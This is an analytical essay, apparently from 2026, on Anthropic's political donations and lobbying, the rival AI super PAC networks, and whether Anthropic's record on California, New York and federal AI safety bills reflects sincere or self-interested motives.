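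Names in a filing can still mislead, as when Perplexity gave $100,000 through Perplex AI and Brockman donated in a personal capacity. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the center's complaint that two of Leading the Future's affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. Leading the Future gave each affiliate $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Federal Election Commission could not rule on the complaint without a quorum.

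In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project accused Build American AI of promoting the industry's arguments through undisclosed influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The group campaigns against large technology companies, but it drew on a WIRED investigation. If the account is accurate, viewers could not tell that they were watching paid political messages, which is arguably worse than not knowing who funded the sponsor.

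### The case against industry money as a whole

Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter limits on political money, objects to both networks. In its September case study, the group calculated that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. It named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers, and Sam Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the individuals. The figure combines money given to promote AI regulation with money given to prevent it. If it includes both of Anthropic's donations, they account for up to 22% of it, although Anthropic had ruled out using either on elections.

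The center argues that when an industry's largest companies dominate the debate over how to regulate it, other people's views "are drowned out." A super PAC can decide who is able to run a serious campaign, and the winners may then hesitate to oppose the companies that helped elect them. Lobbyists continue to promote the companies' interests after the election. The center compares AI companies to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries, which have spent heavily in similar ways. As an example of a neglected public concern, it cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

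This argument fits Leading the Future better than Anthropic on the general question of whether to regulate AI more, because Quinnipiac's polls suggest that most people already held the view Anthropic was paying to promote.

The argument applies more clearly to Anthropic's influence over which AI problems get attention. Rival companies can have too much of that influence even when they disagree about solutions. The center lists job losses, environmental damage, threats to privacy and election deepfakes among the public's concerns, and none of Anthropic's four priorities in February addressed them. Legislators who listened mainly to the two networks' donors would hear a lot about state preemption and rules for the most capable models, but much less about electricity bills.

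The midterms provide mixed evidence that money drowned out the public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout", and both networks largely avoided contested races in the fall. Voters had clearly made themselves heard on data centers, but many of the advertisements gave them little chance to connect a candidate with AI. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

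Public Citizen's *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) measures corporate election money more narrowly, counting only contributions of at least $5,000 from for-profit corporations to super PACs and similar committees. By this count, cryptocurrency, technology and online betting companies had given $294 million, or 57% of all disclosed corporate money in the midterms. By the fall, the corporate total had risen from $517 million to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Claypool calls a super PAC "corporate supremacist" if it puts an industry's interests ahead of either party and is willing to support or attack candidates from both.

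Leading the Future received $50.1 million of this corporate money, two-thirds of the total it had raised. Claypool attributes $50 million of that to Andreessen Horowitz as a firm, apparently including gifts that NOTUS had attributed to its two founders personally. The remaining $100,000 equals Perplexity's gift. Claypool does not count the donations from Brockman and his wife as corporate because they gave as individuals.

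Anthropic's donation is also missing from Public Citizen's corporate total. Claypool notes that the $20 million "does not yet appear" in election filings, and it never will if Public First Action obeys the restriction. Campaign Legal Center's total may therefore exaggerate Anthropic's part in the elections, while Public Citizen's omits one of the largest openly announced corporate gifts in the fight over AI rules. Claypool's total also excludes $65 million that Meta was spending on state-level super PACs to oppose legislators who support AI regulation. That is more than both of Anthropic's donations combined, so treating the industry as a single bloc hides how uneven the two sides' spending is.

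The Campaign Legal Center proposes stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the requirement that super PACs stay independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Claypool supports the Abolish Super PACs Act, a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, and the DISCLOSE Act, which targets dark money.

Disclosure rules could reveal who gave the $5.5 million but would change little for Anthropic, which already announces its gifts. Limits on election spending would restrict the network's super PACs, but Anthropic could still pay for advertisements about legislation. The proposals would do more to address Transformer's complaint than to address the center's own objection to companies dominating policy debates.

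### Groups that warn about AI

In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about possible harms from AI. If so, legislators may hear the same concerns from several groups without realizing that the groups share donors.

Bass (2026) had gone further three days earlier, calling for a congressional investigation in a social media post. Bass claimed that a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, held more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and funded much of the AI safety movement, including METR, which tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. Bass concluded that these groups needed Anthropic to succeed and could not judge it independently, and described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll."

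There is evidence for some links of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* cites an NBC disclosure that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, partly funds the Tarbell Center. The center was paying the salary of a fellow at NBC. Another group, the Secure AI Project, promotes state AI safety laws and does not publicly name its donors. The Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Moskovitz's grantmaking organization, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The project's policy director also worked there.

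These facts about grants and careers don't show that Anthropic told anyone what to say. Even if Bass is right about the stock, a grant from a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic is not a payment from Anthropic. The foundation would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but that is not evidence that it used its grants to protect the company.

Large totals can also make the donor network around Coefficient Giving look more political than it is. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls a New York Post article "deceptive" for its use of a Bull Moose Project report. According to the Post, these donors had spent $5.9 billion and given more than $611 million to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations. If the smaller sum is part of the larger one, about 90% of the money went elsewhere. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, the executive director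 of Build American AI, who criticized the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer's organization belongs to a well-funded network with an interest in discrediting AI safety groups.

Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's executive director, told the Washington Examiner that the center "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors." A spokesman for the Secure AI Project told the Examiner that the public overwhelmingly supports AI safeguards in the states where it works, which probably explains much of the interest from legislators. That may be true, but it doesn't identify the project's funders.

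The Tarbell Center's own publication offers some evidence of independence. Transformer, an editorially independent project of the center, criticized Public First Action's hidden donors and revealed the restriction on Anthropic's money. Its *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* asked why Amodei's policy proposals were "so timid" if the danger was so great. The Center for AI Safety, another group that warns about AI, attacked Anthropic in November, shortly before the company's planned stock offering. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. A group trying to protect Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to attack the company at that time.

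Donors can influence a debate without giving instructions. They tend to fund people who already share their concerns, which allows those people to publish more and meet more legislators. This can make an opinion seem more widespread than it is. A group that criticizes Amodei for timidity may still be part of this pattern, because its criticism also pushes toward stricter rules. Legislators have reason to ask these groups about their funding, though they can't tell from the answer whether a warning is correct.

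### Anthropic's registered lobbying

Anthropic spends more on registered lobbying than OpenAI but less than the largest technology companies. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft spent about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million. Axios reported that Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent another $5.9 million in the third.

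Anthropic's lobbying nearly tripled from a year earlier, while Google's and Microsoft's stayed about the same. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) casts doubt on this, since its totals imply that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million that quarter, compared with nearly $2 million for Anthropic. POGO found that the three companies together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second.

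Lobbying reports greatly understate what Anthropic spends on politics. With the February donation, its total for the first half of the year was about $23.5 million, more than three times what Google spent on registered lobbying. But Google's figure omits its support for groups such as Chamber of Progress, and Meta's omits its state super PACs. The large companies also have far more lobbyists in Washington than Anthropic does. Six companies, including Anthropic, hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet hired 88 and Meta 86.

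Axios reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls and safety standards, but also on military procurement, AI in health care and funding for an Energy Department program. The last three have little to do with AI safety and are ordinary subjects for a company that wants to sell to the government.

### If Anthropic had stayed out

Anthropic justified its donation partly by pointing to the money behind opponents of AI regulation. Brad Carson made a similar argument in a June press release, quoted by Axios, promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". On this view, a company that declines to donate on principle leaves the debate to opponents of regulation.

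Those opponents, Leading the Future and its affiliates, claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers behind them. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, but Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress told The American Prospect that the super PAC opposes every specific proposal. If Anthropic had given nothing, its opponents would probably have kept spending and faced less resistance.

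But Public First Action would still have had money from others without Anthropic's donation. Other donors had given it about $60 million by the end of June, and it raised $20 million in ten days that month. Some of them may have followed Anthropic's example. Cohen, however, told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz) had motivated him in particular. His explanation also shows how spending on one side can provoke spending on the other, which makes it hard for either to stop.

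The restriction weakens the argument further, because Anthropic's money could not pay to defend candidates whom Leading the Future attacked. It could pay for lobbying on bills and for public campaigns to answer Build American AI. Election advertising funded by other donors did not reliably protect candidates either. Alex Bores lost 39.1% to 35.0%, according to Everything-PR's *AI's $27M Super PAC War in NY-12* (2026), although his supporters had outspent his opponents.

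Anthropic could also have made its donations conditional on Public First Action naming the donors behind its super PAC money, or campaigned for a disclosure law that would bind both networks. Altman has said he "would love to see money out of politics in general", as Claypool notes, although another of his companies gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. A disclosure condition might have driven away some donors who wanted to stay anonymous, but Anthropic could have asked for it without giving up any of its AI policies.

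## Anthropic's record on rules that would bind it

The best public evidence on whether Anthropic supports AI rules for its own benefit is its record on specific bills, especially those that would restrict its products or save it money.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence of its motives only if other motives would have led it to act differently. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic asks its employees to compare how likely they would be to see the same behavior if the leadership were truthful and if it cared most about winning the AI race and had to mislead its staff. Anthropic would probably support a popular rule that placed little burden on it in either case, so support for a more burdensome rule would give outsiders better evidence of its motives.

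### Bills in California, New York and Congress

The first serious test was California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The early text would also have created a state office for frontier models and let the state penalize a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurred.

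Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only with changes. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions in advance, and it wanted legislators to remove the new office the bill would create. In August legislators dropped the office and limited most penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this, and the company never formally endorsed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047, which fits the July objections better than the company's final position.

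The original bill would probably have hurt some rivals more than Anthropic. Anthropic had already published a safety policy in 2023, while Meta released open-weight models and could have been held responsible for versions that other people altered. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have had good reason to support the strict text. Anthropic instead used its influence to make the bill less strict. This counts against the theory that it wanted to burden competitors, but also against its image as a company that welcomes tough regulation.

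SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, required much less. In its endorsement, Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic mainly gave up the freedom to stop following them. Few of its competitors were willing to ask for even that limit, but the endorsement does not show that Anthropic would accept a heavy burden.

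New York's RAISE Act was more demanding when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It carried larger fines and barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark criticized its definitions as too broad and its fines as a danger to smaller companies, although its spending threshold already exempted most of them. Anthropic took no formal position on the bill. It welcomed the law in December, after amendments had brought it close to California's, which has no such ban.

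The federal attempts to block state AI laws tested Anthropic differently, because they would have saved it money. Amodei argued against a ten-year moratorium in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard that could eventually replace the state laws. A moratorium would have brought OpenAI and Google the same savings, so Anthropic gained no obvious advantage over them by opposing it, and its opposition angered the White House. The savings would have been small, but this is the clearest case from 2025 of Anthropic acting against its immediate interest.

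The costs in this table are rough estimates based on what each measure would have required.

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to rivals | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Moderate: yearly audits and possible lawsuits | Similar for OpenAI and Google, higher for Meta | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval without endorsing |
| SB 53 (2025) | Low: mostly existing practice | Low for OpenAI and Google, higher for developers that published less | Endorsed it before it passed |
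| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Moderate: large fines and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Similar for other large developers | Criticized it, with no formal position |
| RAISE Act, amended version | Low | Low | Welcomed it |
| Federal moratorium on state laws (2025) | A small saving | The same saving | Opposed it |

Anthropic supported the less demanding rules and tried to soften, or declined to back, the more demanding ones. A self-interested company would do that, but so would a sincere one that thought only modest bills could pass. Amodei gave roughly the second explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling the earlier measures insufficient but all that had seemed possible. This is believable for SB 53, which came a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It is less convincing for SB 1047 itself, because the legislature was considering a stronger bill and Anthropic helped to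 weaken it.

### The promise to pause

Later in February 2026, after announcing the donation, Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. It had committed to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

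This was Anthropic's only rule that could have caused it large losses without harming its rivals. Dropping it is evidence against the idea that the company will accept such losses for safety. The decision is consistent with Anthropic's argument for a law that binds everyone, but until Congress passes one, neither a law nor Anthropic's promise protects the public.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her comments appear in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf also objected that Anthropic's policies had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. That criticism applies only partly to the February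 donation, because the dangers Anthropic wanted the government to regulate included AI-enabled cyberattacks, and people had recently used Claude to steal Mexican government data.

SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, did not prevent the change. The law holds a developer to its current safety plan but allows it to rewrite that plan if it publishes the new version and explains why.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

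When it gave the second $20 million, Anthropic asked for considerably more regulation than it had in February. It wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because models were improving quickly. It asked for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models, the main measures in its June framework. The company made the same case to the states. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

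A power to block releases could cost Anthropic far more than any fine in the state laws. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about eight minutes. If a government block on a new model reduced Anthropic's sales by 1% for a month, the company would lose about $55 million, more than both of its donations. The July requests are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the endorsement of SB 53, if Anthropic wanted a power the government could actually use.

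Anthropic also called its framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date." Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards and require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's proposals also included independent checks and also struck safety advocates as weak.

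### The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic first showed legislators how it would turn its framework into law when its representatives privately shared a draft bill. Politico obtained the draft and described it on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72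 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) reports that a federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to halt the model.

Lansing found the threshold of 50 people shocking. California's SB 53 already used the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but it uses them to decide which dangers a developer must plan for, while the draft used them to decide when the government may act. The draft also required the danger to be imminent, which is a much harder test to meet. Even if evaluators found that a model would help a competent biologist make a weapon within a year, a judge could rule that no attack was imminent.

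Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That could happen if courts treated the new test as a limit on powers the government already uses, such as the export controls that the Trump administration imposed on two Anthropic models in June. The high threshold and the need for a judge's approval would have given Anthropic some protection from such an order. They would also protect any other developer from officials who wanted to punish it, so the provisions could serve both a fair principle and Anthropic's own interest.

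The draft resembles Anthropic's position on SB 1047. In 2024 the company wanted the state to wait until carelessness had caused a catastrophe. In 2026 it wanted the federal government to act earlier, but only once a catastrophe was imminent. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the company's framework. If so, the power "to slow or block" dangerous models was narrower than most readers of the July announcement would have guessed.

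Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. This is compatible with the company's position in February, when it said it would accept preemption in return for stronger federal safeguards. It is doubtful that the draft's safeguards were stronger. They added independent evaluation, but the bill's critics thought the government could rarely have acted on the results.

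Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill is the best evidence that the company's commercial interests shape its policy proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the month before, Amodei (2026) had called for slower development and complained that the company's support for regulation got it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The draft gave critics specific provisions to object to. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry".

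Anthropic promised within days to revise the bill. Hashim had feared that the bill would prevent stronger regulation, but by early December it had not. At that time, Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go well beyond the draft. He based it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. After building a much more capable model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

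This waiting period would restrict something Anthropic considers vital to its business. By Mowshowitz's reading of the stock-market filing, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Its quarterly revenue rose about 45% over the summer. If a delay postponed one such increase by a quarter, Anthropic would forgo about $7.6 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the wait would slow research rather than sales, and customers could not turn to an American competitor that was free to move faster. Even so, the possible loss is far larger than the cost of publishing a safety report.

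An equal wait for every company would also tend to preserve their current order. Anthropic was at or near the front in November, and a company in that position loses less from a speed limit than one trying to catch up. But if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, as Amodei believes, the leader has the most to gain from having no limit.

The proposal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's motives if Anthropic expects it to become law, since a company can safely ask for a costly law that it expects to fail. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

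Voluntary steps are better evidence, because they place demands on the company whether or not Congress acts. Anthropic committed in September to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and had begun working with them by November. Amodei described further steps toward following his own proposals. All of these are much weaker than the abandoned promise to pause, however. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

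People who want stricter rules were not satisfied with the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

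The Center for AI Safety's November statement criticized Anthropic's conduct more than its proposals, contrasting the company's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to build such AI first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including supporters of faster AI development as well as safety researchers, so the signatures do not measure support for stricter laws. The complaint is fair, but Amodei would reply that a leading company has more influence over the others, though he concedes that staying ahead "also accelerates the field."

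### Too weak and too heavy

Critics who find Anthropic's proposals too weak contradict many of those who call them a barrier to competition. Audits too lenient to protect the public would probably also cost too little to keep companies out of the market.

Some of the complaints are compatible, because a law can cover too many companies and still require too little of each. Sacks mostly objected to how many companies the rules would eventually reach, while Hashim objected to how little the government could do about a dangerous model. A badly written bill could burden a medium-sized developer with paperwork and still leave the largest developers free to release any model they liked.

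The safety advocates' complaint also describes a different kind of regulatory capture from the one Sacks alleged. An industry can benefit when a weak law takes the place of a stronger one, especially if the weak law overrides state laws. By that standard, Anthropic's draft compares unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. The November plan looks better, since in some respects it asks for more than any law the company had previously supported.

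### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it warned in the filing that its political work could hurt its business. In passages quoted by Lansing, the company says it has advocated rules that could "increase our compliance burdens, limit our product development or deployment flexibility" or "slow our growth relative to competitors." Anthropic also lists contributions and support for political organizations among its activities, which would include the donations to Public First Action, and warns that such work could provoke "political backlash" or "disproportionate regulatory action".

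Anthropic had little choice but to tell investors that it was campaigning for rules that could cost them money, though someone defending the company might treat the disclosure as an admission against interest. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a company that sells shares must disclose the important risks. Investors can sue if it leaves one out. An extra warning takes almost no effort to add and may prevent a lawsuit, so lawyers include many.

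Anthropic's lawyers included more risk warnings than most. The risk section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. With so many warnings, any one of them is weak evidence that Anthropic expects the loss it describes.

An invented example shows how little readers can learn about motive from the warning. Suppose 95% of companies that sincerely wanted strict rules would include the warning, as would 90% of companies that wanted the rules for their own benefit. A reader who initially thought the two motives equally likely would put the chance of sincerity at 51% after reading it.

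The phrase "relative to competitors" conflicts with the theory that the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more. But it appears in a sentence that also covers "industry standards", which may bind only the companies that adopt them. In a separate warning about industry-wide oversight of frontier AI, Anthropic wrote that the measures "would apply to us" and could "slow our growth", without mentioning competitors. If every developer slowed down, Anthropic could grow less and still keep or improve its position. Anthropic had no reason to mention that possibility in a list of risks, so its absence is not evidence either way.

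Anthropic wrote that regulators "have" used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less open competitors face, and that its advocacy has already drawn criticism and scrutiny. These statements about the past deserve more weight than statements about what "could" happen. The company is legally responsible for them, and they show that its openness and political activity have had drawbacks. They do not show that Anthropic expected those drawbacks when it chose to be open and politically active, or that they outweighed the benefits.

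Lansing goes further, writing that the company weighed the risk and decided it was worthwhile. Anthropic plainly knew of the risk and carried on, but the quoted warnings contain no such calculation. The warnings also reflect their intended readers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

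The description of Anthropic's ownership may matter more than the warnings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. New shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop Anthropic from supporting a law that reduced its profits, though the structure doesn't require its leaders to support any particular law.

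### Benefits that don't depend on the law

Anthropic can gain from campaigning for regulation even if no bill passes. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down what made them choose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, but the reputation also helps Anthropic hire scarce researchers. Lansing argues, less charitably, that supporting a law such as SB 53 is good publicity and makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

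These benefits are ordinary and harm nobody if the reputation is accurate. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model has good reason to prefer a careful supplier. The danger is that Anthropic could earn the reputation from its general statements while the details of its bills protect it, since far more people will read a donation announcement than a definition of "imminent" risk.

Influence over those details is probably the most valuable thing the company can gain short of regulatory capture. Legislators with few technical staff often start from a text that someone else has written. Anthropic's draft would have decided which three dangers counted, who could pay the evaluators and how certain a judge had to be. Each choice is defensible, and Anthropic knows more than most legislators about how such rules would work in practice. It would also find it easiest to follow a law that resembled its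 existing procedures.

A company that depends on its reputation for safety is also easier to embarrass. Safety advocates had no votes in Congress or shares in Anthropic, but four days after Politico described the company's bill, they got it to promise changes. That pressure works only when outsiders can read the text, and Anthropic had shown the bill to legislators in private.
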